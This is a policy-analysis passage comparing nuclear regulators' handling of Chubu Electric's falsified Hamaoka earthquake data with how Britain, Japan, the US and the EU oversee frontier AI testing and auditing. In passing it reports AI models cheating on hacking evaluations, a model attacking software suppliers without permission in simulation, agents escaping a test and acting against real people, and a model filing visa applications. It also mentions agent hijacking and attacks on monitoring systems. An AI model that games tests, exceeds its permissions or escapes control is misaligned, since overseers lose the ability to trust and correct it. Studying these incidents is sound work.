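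The NRA could have checked a sample of the cases, even though it could not have read everything. For unit 4 alone, Chubu's staff went through about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence when looking for similar cases. The company identified one or other of the two methods in 108 of the 225 cases, mainly from the contractor's reports, and one record even includes a note that staff were swapping waves. If the NRA had picked five of the 225 cases at random and asked for the original reports, it would have had about a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one of those 108. The check would have worked only if the reviewers understood the reports and the company handed over the real ones.

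Rerunning the calculations would have worked only if the NRA had used fresh random numbers. With Chubu's own random numbers, rerunning a set chosen by the first method would have produced exactly the same waves and seemed to confirm Chubu's result. With fresh numbers, an honest company's result should be lower than the regulator's about half the time. It would be lower in ten out of ten unrelated cases only about once in a thousand tries, so luck would be a poor explanation for that pattern.

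Tatsumi told the Diet that, according to the lawyers' report, Chubu had feared an independent rerun by the NRA more than anything else, and that some of the fraud would not have happened if the NRA had routinely done reruns. Shimbun Akahata reported the exchange. Tatsumi opposes the government, but the claim is specific and anyone can check it against the published report. If it is true, even occasional reruns would have been worth doing to deter the company.

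The NRA could have chosen the random numbers itself before Chubu ran any calculations, which would have taken even less work. The company could still have argued about the geological faults, but it could not have kept drawing new numbers until it got a result it liked.

Tomoyuki Sugiyama, the commissioner who had complained about the rushed vote on reactor lifetimes, gave a speech in 2026 to the annual conference of JANSI, the nuclear industry's own safety body. Sugiyama's personal view was that reviews designed to catch lies would be unrealistic, because a review depends on each side trusting the other's competence and morals, and becomes difficult as soon as the regulator considers that the other side might be lying.

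This is partly right, because reviewers and engineers have to discuss uncertain geology frankly, and they will do it badly if every question sounds like an accusation. But randomly checking every company doesn't imply that any of them is suspected of wrongdoing, and financial auditors carry out such checks on clients they have no reason to suspect. The NRA had also been warned by its discovery of altered rock descriptions from Tsuruga, three years before it accepted Chubu's figures.

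Hamaoka may not be the only plant where the NRA accepted a company's data without checking it. Friends of the Earth Japan, which wants stricter regulation, says the NRA did not check the original data on the ageing of the reactor vessel at Takahama 1. The group got this claim from campaigners who want old reactors closed, so it needs confirming.

### Whether the system failed or worked

Oversight arguably failed because Chubu deceived the NRA throughout a review that had lasted about a decade, and the NRA accepted the central figure without seeing the records behind it. Chubu's managers, its internal checkers and the NRA's reviewers could each have stopped this earlier, but none did. According to a summary by the software engineer Wakasugi, the lawyers also blamed features of the system that made fraud unlikely to be discovered.

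The NRA arguably succeeded, because it took a tip seriously, kept asking until it got the originals, and then stopped the review. Units 3 and 4 never restarted on the false figures. An agency that depended on the industry's goodwill might have accepted the first technical explanation, and NISA had tolerated obvious delays and gaps. The NRA's independence let it halt the review on its own authority while the government was pressing for more restarts.

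Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different parts of the NRA's work. The NRA handled the fraud well once it knew, apart from taking ten months to get an admission. The review, however, was supposed to test the evidence and failed to do so. The NRA learned of the fraud only because one person decided to speak, and regulators can't rely on that happening.

Protected reporting is still one of the few ways to learn what a company has left out, since insiders know about the runs that nobody submitted. At Hamaoka, warnings inside the company achieved nothing from 2018 onwards, but a report to an outside body with the power to demand documents ended the practice. A regulator therefore needs its own channel for reports and people able to follow them up. It can't treat an absence of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong, though, because very few people may know about a problem. At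 Chubu, only a small group in one department reviewed the choice of waves.

Formal independence did not protect the NRA from this kind of deception, and Chubu did not need to lobby or threaten anyone. The NRA rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but this means the applicant also produces the evidence. Unless the regulator chooses some of the evidence, a dishonest company can satisfy a strict standard by choosing what to submit. An AI company could do the same if it decides which test results an assessor sees.

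### What the NRA has changed

The NRA had changed little by early December 2026. In January it decided to send other operators a notice urging them to prepare their application documents properly, according to WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear group. The governor of Shizuoka prefecture, where Hamaoka stands, asked for a review of the whole screening system that month. The NRA said in its annual report that it would consider improvements. In November Yamanaka told the Diet that the NRA was thinking of requiring companies to keep important data traceable, but that it would not rerun their calculations.

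Traceable records would be an improvement because they would preserve the rejected runs, but somebody has to check them. Sugiyama hoped the companies would keep such records voluntarily, so that the NRA or a third party could check them "if necessary". At Hamaoka, the NRA saw no need to check until it received the tip.

An IAEA team began a peer review of the NRA in Japan on January 26, the day the inspectors went into Chubu's headquarters. By the NRA's account, the team praised the regulator's transparent decisions and advised it to concentrate on the most important risks and to keep its experts. Such reviews examine the regulator and not the companies' data, so they are unlikely to reveal that a company has lied.

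The NRA then mishandled evidence itself. In November Tatsumi asked for the documents behind Yamanaka's figure of 10 to 20 per cent. The secretariat sent charts that a staff member had redrawn with AI, apparently to make a blurred image clearer. The first version contained unreadable text. The second showed acceleration instead of velocity, and its curves had a different shape from the original's. Tatsumi's office found the errors by comparing the charts with the originals in the lawyers' published report. Yamanaka apologised on December 3 and told the secretariat to check the accuracy of anything it makes with AI.

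## Government AI testers inside ministries: Britain and Japan

At Hamaoka, a company misled a regulator that had the legal power to demand its records. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. It tests the most advanced AI models, often before release, but only if their developers agree. Japan has a similar institute in an agency under METI, the ministry that housed NISA. Neither institute can license a model or stop one.

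### Who can direct the British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The idea came from a Downing Street meeting earlier that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promoted the AI industry.

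In July 2026 a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Testing and promotion stayed together. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) states that responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI moved there too. A new AI Taskforce, which serves the prime minister, is meant to "unlock the opportunities" that AI holds for growth. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

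The institute has no statute of its own, so it has no formal independence. Burnham could move it by announcement, and a prime minister could presumably shrink it or replace its director much the same way. Its director was Adam Beaumont in December 2025 and Henry de Zoete by September 2026. Nothing suggests that ministers removed anyone for an unwelcome finding, but no law would have prevented it.

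Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and is now the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. An adviser who understands the dangers is useful to a prime minister, and there is no sign that Leung's other job affected a test. But people at NISA worried about officials who regulated reactors and later promoted them, and Leung worked on testing AI and promoting it at the same time.

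Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs agreed in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. He could no longer direct the institute by then, so his case is much milder than the retirement jobs that Japanese regulators used to take, but serving ministers can still see that such jobs exist.

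### Money, staff and skill

The institute's money comes from the government, not from fees on the companies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget set aside £500 million, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. But that money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share is unclear. The government is also putting £1.6 billion into Britain's own AI companies and hardware. A minister gave the House of Lords that figure in an answer that also praised the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

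The institute grew quickly. By February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and by that May its technical team had more than 30 researchers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing some of the best technical people into government, although it pays less than the private sector. That is probably right, judging by the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. NISA's officials, by contrast, normally moved to another part of METI after two or three years.

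Much of this research uses tests that the institute designed itself, whereas the NRA had no tests of its own at Hamaoka. The institute's cyber ranges, for example, are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a complete cyberattack without help. The institute also publishes results that cast doubt on its own methods. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, and that the usual limits on computing power change how capable a model appears.

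In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation that found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In another report, the institute said such results call for caution mainly because its simulated networks lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

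These reports are good evidence of expertise, because building the test networks takes experts. An agency more anxious about its reputation might also not have disclosed how much easier those networks are to attack than real ones. The reports are weaker evidence of independence in practice, because a high score on a hacking test doesn't necessarily contradict anything the company has said. Stronger evidence would be a case where OpenAI called a model safe and the institute publicly disagreed.

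### Access by consent

The institute can't make a company hand over a model. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

Access then improved. By June 2026 the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. It also does research with the companies it tests. It worked with Anthropic on a study of training-data poisoning, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. To find weaknesses, it has even attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI. The institute learns things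 from joint research that it would not learn from inspections, but it also has more to lose if it quarrels with a company.

The institute lost access to new models in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold the models until US agencies had reviewed them, so the loss had little to do with British companies or ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. That month, the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham in Parliament about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Politico and Financial Times reports may describe the same episode.

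Even seventeen days matters because some models come out only weeks apart, and a test is much less useful once the public has the model. NISA never had this problem, because no foreign government could tell TEPCO to keep Japanese inspectors out. A British statute could protect the institute from British ministers but could do little about a request from the US government.

The institute can't delay a release either. It can warn a developer privately, and its testing before release has found dozens of weaknesses, some of which the companies have presumably fixed. But a developer that disagrees can still release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when public and company assessments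 differ.

### What the institute publishes, and who checks it

The institute publishes a great deal, though no law gives it the right to do so. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI presumably disliked the report, and no British law would have stopped it from withholding its next model from the institute in response.

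The AI Security Institute has also been open about a serious failure of its own. During a routine hacking test, AI agents escaped its control and took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, then an account of its new security measures, and in October an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, listed the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a source of the summer's incidents. NISA, by comparison, kept no record of its evaluations of the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi.

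Publication is harder to judge when the findings concern the government. On November 29, 2026, the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought, but were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

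The message was unwelcome in one sense, and the directors deserve credit for writing it, but it also supported what Burnham wanted to say. Outsiders don't know whether they would have seen a letter that criticised his AI policy.

Parliament can question the institute, though not always promptly. The House of Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026. On September 7 its chairman, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute gave evidence on October 13.

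Foreign colleagues provide a different kind of check. The institute belongs to an international network of government testers, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice. It also evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. Several other countries' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, so they can find faults in it. These contacts may keep the testing up to date, but they aren't much like an IAEA peer review, in which foreign regulators also ask whether the agency has enough independence and power.

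### The argument over a British AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* recalls. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers then planned a bill that would make the companies' voluntary promises binding and turn the government's AI testing institute into an arm's-length body, outside a minister's daily control. The government had passed no such law by December 2026.

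In April 2026 Narayan was still telling Parliament that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that the institute's role was to gather evidence for government decisions. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling that autumn to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Two parliamentary committees have since asked for legislation, but they want rather different things. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called on the government to act immediately. The committee wanted an AI law and what Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) described as a new oversight body "with teeth". It was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy, sexual deepfakes and access to redress. Most of these are outside the institute's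 work, though it does study AI-generated child sexual abuse material. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a minister told MPs that the institute's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. So the September proposal would not necessarily give the institute a statute, though people sometimes cite it as if it would.

The business committee's report of November 18 lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of power to demand a model, require evidence of safety before release, make companies report incidents, and restrict or halt a model's use. It also recommends better protection for whistleblowers, which the Hamaoka case suggests would be worth having.

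None of the ten gaps concerns the institute's independence from ministers. The committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for broad questions, such as how much danger society should tolerate, but riskier for a decision about a single model whose developer has just promised to build a data centre in Britain. If the government gave the institute the power to stop a release but left it in the Cabinet Office, beside the taskforce for AI growth, the institute would be much more like NISA than it is now.

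The magazine Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. One of its principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, which Britain doesn't yet require. The institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, so it may soon help write the rules as well as test models.

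The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview in early December and rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he objected because rules made by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas. This is a real concern, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company that dislikes a British rule could release its model late in Britain or not at all. Japanese utilities, by contrast, could not move their reactors elsewhere to avoid rules they disliked.

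But this argument against compelling the companies doesn't apply to protecting the institute. Parliament could fix the director's term, guarantee a budget for several years and let the institute publish without a minister's consent. None of that would place a duty on foreign developers. Some companies might dislike a tester that ministers can't restrain, but they already accept critical reports from the institute. The 17-day interruption also showed that the voluntary system doesn't guarantee the access Reynolds wants to protect.

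### Japan's institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. METI's minister appoints the agency's head and sets its goals. About ten ministries and agencies, including the Cabinet Office and the defence ministry, help direct the institute's work. The institute's first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan.

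In September 2024 the institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems and another on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Both guides are voluntary for companies.

In May 2025 the Diet passed Japan's first general law on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act. It set up a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister to plan how Japan should develop and use AI. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give the companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate under the law, but it sets no fines for those that don't. The law did not create a licence for AI models or a regulator to issue one.

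The institute therefore resembles NISA most closely in who is in charge of it. The institute's host answers to METI, as NISA did, and METI now wants Japan's AI industry to grow. The institute also depends on companies for access and information, as NISA did in practice despite its legal powers. If a finding threatened a project METI was funding, no law would protect the people who wanted to publish the finding.

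Despite the resemblance, the AI institute's role differs from NISA's. Utilities had to satisfy NISA's reviewers and inspectors, so they had much to gain from influencing it. No company needs the institute's approval to release a model, so an AI company gains little by weakening its guides, and the institute can't mistakenly approve a dangerous system. The developers of the most capable models are mostly foreign, so METI also has less reason to protect them than it had to protect TEPCO. NISA sat entirely within METI, but other ministries are involved in the AI institute and could object if METI pressured it.

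The NSC is a better comparison. It also wrote guides that it could not enforce, but they mattered because NISA relied on them. The institute's guides could become similarly important if a ministry required suppliers to follow them, or if companies cited them as proof that a product was safe. Companies would then have a reason to care what the guides said, and the institute's place under METI would matter far more than it does today.

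### Whether testers belong in government

Speed is the best argument for putting a tester inside a ministry. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, and by the following February the institute had begun testing models before their release. Creating an independent commission takes legislation, and Japan took 18 months to replace NISA even after three reactors had melted down. Because AI changes every few months, having a tester that depends on a ministry is better than waiting for a parliament to approve an independent one.

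Access to secret information is another reason to put AI testers inside a ministry. The British institute studies whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The government partnered it with bodies including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and it has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre. A university or charity would find it hard to get the same help. But a body can handle secrets without belonging to a ministry that promotes an industry. Japan's NRA, for example, is responsible for nuclear security as well as safety, and it makes decisions on both in its own name.

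The hiring argument is less clear. Researchers seem to accept lower government pay because the work is important and they can see models that few others can. A separate public agency could offer the same work and access, and perhaps better pay. But the institute's directors can reach the prime minister within a day, as they did in November, and ambitious people may value that more than legal independence.

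One objection to putting testers inside ministries is that ministers can quietly steer the testing, by deciding which risks to fund work on or which findings to hold back until after an announcement. Moving the British institute to the Cabinet Office has brought it closer to the people most able to do this. A ministry can also damage trust in a tester without interfering in its work. After Fukushima, the public seems to have judged the regulator as part of the government, and the British institute would probably lose trust in the same way if people stopped believing what ministers said about AI.

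## The United States: voluntary agreements and company-hired auditors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce, and like the British institute it has no legal power over developers. In September 2026 the White House got six companies to promise that they would hire auditors to examine their safety controls.

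### The center in the Commerce Department

Joe Biden's administration announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. By the end of that year, it and the British institute had jointly tested one model from each company and published the results.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the institute its present name, complaining that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The center would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It would also be the industry's main contact in the government, compare American models with those of rival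 countries, and guard American companies against foreign rules it considered burdensome.

The last of these tasks is promotion. NISA worked for a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but its own duties concerned safety. The center has duties in both safety and promotion. So does its department, which Trump ordered in July 2025 to set up a programme promoting exports of American AI.

The center does badly on the first of the five questions, who can direct it. It has no statute of its own, and Lutnick changed its name and purpose by announcement. Its budget has also been small, and Congress let NIST spend only up to $10 million on it in 2024.

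The center does better on expertise. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center's staff found something the company had missed, unlike the Japanese inspectors, who used a copied checklist.

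On the third question, the center has no power to compel developers. It has access to unreleased models only because their developers allow it, and a developer can release a model regardless of what the center finds.

No law guarantees the center's right to publish either. Its best-known report from 2025 found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well have been accurate, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick welcomed it as proof of American superiority, so its publication is weak evidence that the center is independent in practice. An equally critical report on an American company, published against the secretary's wishes, would be much stronger evidence.

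The center belongs to the same network of government testers as the British institute, and the two evaluated Kimi K3 together. But the center is also instructed to resist burdensome foreign rules, so it is badly placed to report that a foreign rule is better than the American one. Japan's regulators had no such instruction, and the chairman of the NSC still admitted that they had looked for excuses not to follow other countries.

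### The White House takes the lead

In 2026 the White House took on more of the dealings with developers. By early June, Trump had signed an order inviting them to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The review window is 30 days, but participation is voluntary and the government cannot use the review to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

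The companies may still comply with a government request. In September they withheld new models from the British institute because the White House asked them to. A government with that much influence can probably get a developer to delay a release without a law. But the government doesn't have to give reasons for a request, and nobody can appeal against it or require the government to make one.

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. The task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around February 2027. It was also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's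 *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The task force's first action was a response to an accident. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force then told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning was firm, but the task force's job also includes preventing overregulation. The two aims need not conflict in this case, because hardly anyone wants a test model to file visa applications, but they would if an incident suggested that a profitable model should come off the market.

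### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the accord calls for from companies training and deploying frontier models.

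The first layer is a set of internal controls. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also checks whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

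The accord set no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it took over in early 2026.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
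| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The order of these dates is odd. Auditors need criteria to work from, but companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same deadline as the standards. Unless a company moves much faster than it promised, its committee will have little from the auditor to read at that first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

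The companies also write the standards. Under the accord, they will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. These meetings might stop one company from setting itself a much easier test than the others, but they could also produce something like the "convoy system" that the NSC's chairman described in Japan, in which standards were cheap to meet.

### Who controls the auditors

Each company hires its own auditor, so presumably it pays the auditor and can decline to renew the contract. Nobody has announced rules on who qualifies, how long an auditor must stay, or whether a firm can audit a company while selling it other services. Some of the six companies already let outside assessors work on their premises and may name one of those assessors as the auditor.

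The auditor's reports go to the board committee. The published terms don't require a company to show them to the task force, the center in the Commerce Department or the public, so a company could announce that it had passed an audit without disclosing what the auditor examined. It is also unclear whether the auditor can request any record or will see only what the company selects, as the NRA did when Chubu Electric deceived it.

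The board committee is the main safeguard against a manager who wants to hide a bad report. How much it can do depends on who chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of its shareholder votes, so he can choose its board. A director whom the chief executive can replace may still be honest and stubborn, but cannot count on keeping the job after a serious dispute with him about safety.

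Companies face no set penalty for breaking the promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The FTC may offer an indirect legal remedy, because it has long treated some broken promises to consumers, such as those about privacy, as deceptive trade practices. If a company told the public that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could perhaps bring a case. But it would have to choose to do so, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated the dates.

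Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, so the arrangement isn't unreasonable in itself, but American law has safeguards for financial audits. In a listed company, independent directors must appoint the auditor, who may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting. A public board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Congress added these rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned that its auditor had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. The accord's four layers look rather like the private part of this system without its public oversight.

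An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the rules for hiring, paying and checking auditors can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new rules made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely, and the factories under them polluted less.

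Smoke is much easier to measure than a model's alignment, and auditors could compare it with a legal limit. AI auditors will have more room for honest disagreement, which will also make it easier to favor the client. But the six companies are famous and their auditors will have reputations to protect, unlike the obscure firms that measured chimney smoke in Gujarat. That may help keep the audits honest, but only if outsiders eventually learn which ones were wrong.

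### How this compares with Japan in 1991

The American government has largely left AI companies to deal with the most dangerous failures of AI, much as Japan's NSC left utilities to deal with severe accidents in 1991, but the two arrangements differ in several ways.

The accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee, whereas Japan relied on the utilities and occasional checks by officials. It also sets public deadlines, which the NSC rarely did. The accord names some of the risks that controls must cover, including biological weapons, so an AI company that ignored them would clearly be breaking its commitment. Japanese utilities were free to leave out earthquakes and tsunamis.

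Even so, recent incidents seem to have strongly influenced the list of risks. The passage on models breaking into computer systems followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents. The general duty to monitor alignment could cover failures that nobody has seen yet, but each company decides what this duty means in practice. Companies may well concentrate on the failures they can already describe, which is how the Japanese preparations went wrong.

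In other respects, Japan kept more control in 1991 than the United States has now. A reactor still needed a licence, and officials could inspect it and order changes. The NSC left one subject to the companies within an otherwise compulsory system, whereas the American accord covers the whole subject and the companies need no federal licence. If an American official finds a company's controls inadequate, the official can only complain or ask the company to wait.

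Japan's decision also became harder to reverse over time because officials had assured residents that the plants were safe. The same thing could happen in the United States if the government vouches for the companies. At the December meeting, officials and the companies jointly repeated that AI companies' recent discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They may be right, and publishing the details could help attackers. But this reassurance came from the companies that made the discoveries and the officials who supervise them, and an independent regulator could have checked it.

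### The case for promises and the case against

The administration thinks AI companies should police themselves, as Trump told reporters at the signing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the administration's policy as voluntary, concerned with security and supportive of AI adoption. On the companies' side, Zuckerberg cited the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But an audit can raise confidence in a company whether or not the company deserves it.

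The better argument is speed. The companies agreed to dates about nine weeks after signing the accord, and Congress seldom passes anything difficult in that time. The companies also know more about their models than any official does, so rules written in a hurry might require the wrong things. A year of audits, even imperfect ones, would show what an AI auditor can usefully check, and lawmakers could use those lessons.

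The main objection comes from Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he complains that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made a similar complaint about the administration's proposals for national AI legislation in *The empty national AI policy framework*, writing that "power does not regulate itself". His employer, the Brookings Institution, discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors. Their donations evidently did not prevent his criticism, but one author's work can't show how they affect Brookings as a whole.

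Wheeler's objection is right about the accord as it stands. A company that decides what its controls are for, writes the standard and picks its auditor can pass the audit without being safe. The objection would be much weaker if companies let their auditors publish their findings and choose what to examine. The accord doesn't prevent this, so a company that wants people to believe its audit could do so without waiting for the others.

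In July 2023, seven companies gave Biden's White House a set of voluntary commitments, and *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more signatories that September. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but they left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had signed the earlier commitments. More than three years later, they promised outside checks again, but this time they set a date for hiring an auditor. The date is an improvement because on January 1, 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

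### New York's office and the next Congress

At least one state has gone further than the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, provides for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. According to Hochul's announcement, the law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The office assesses the developers and publishes a report every year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was to take effect on January 1, 2027.

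The office is better placed than the center in Washington. Its department supervises banks and insurers and has no particular duty to promote AI, and developers must report to it. But it cannot license a model, and penalties of a few million dollars are very small for companies of this size. It also has to find staff who can judge a safety plan, in a department whose experience is in finance. Otherwise it will depend on the developers' explanations, much as NISA did.

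Federal policy could also remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and wanted Congress to replace them with a national standard. The White House set out proposals for such a law in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (2026), but Congress had not enacted them by July 2026.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering this. So a law requiring audits seems possible even under Trump. The details would be harder to settle, since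 a law that merely copied the accord would force companies to hire auditors but still let them choose, pay and replace them.

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without the president. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expected hearings and subpoenas on AI. In the first year, a committee could ask for the first auditors' reports and the center's unpublished test results. Japan's Diet commission used a similar power to get the papers on the blackout rule, but it did so nearly twenty years late.

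## The European AI Office: legal powers without a separate agency

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had powers over AI developers that the British institute and the American center lack. It can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, test the model, require changes and fine the company. It uses these powers through its European AI Office. But the Office also promotes AI and is not a separate legal entity, so its powers are much stronger than the protections for its independence.

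### What the law requires of developers

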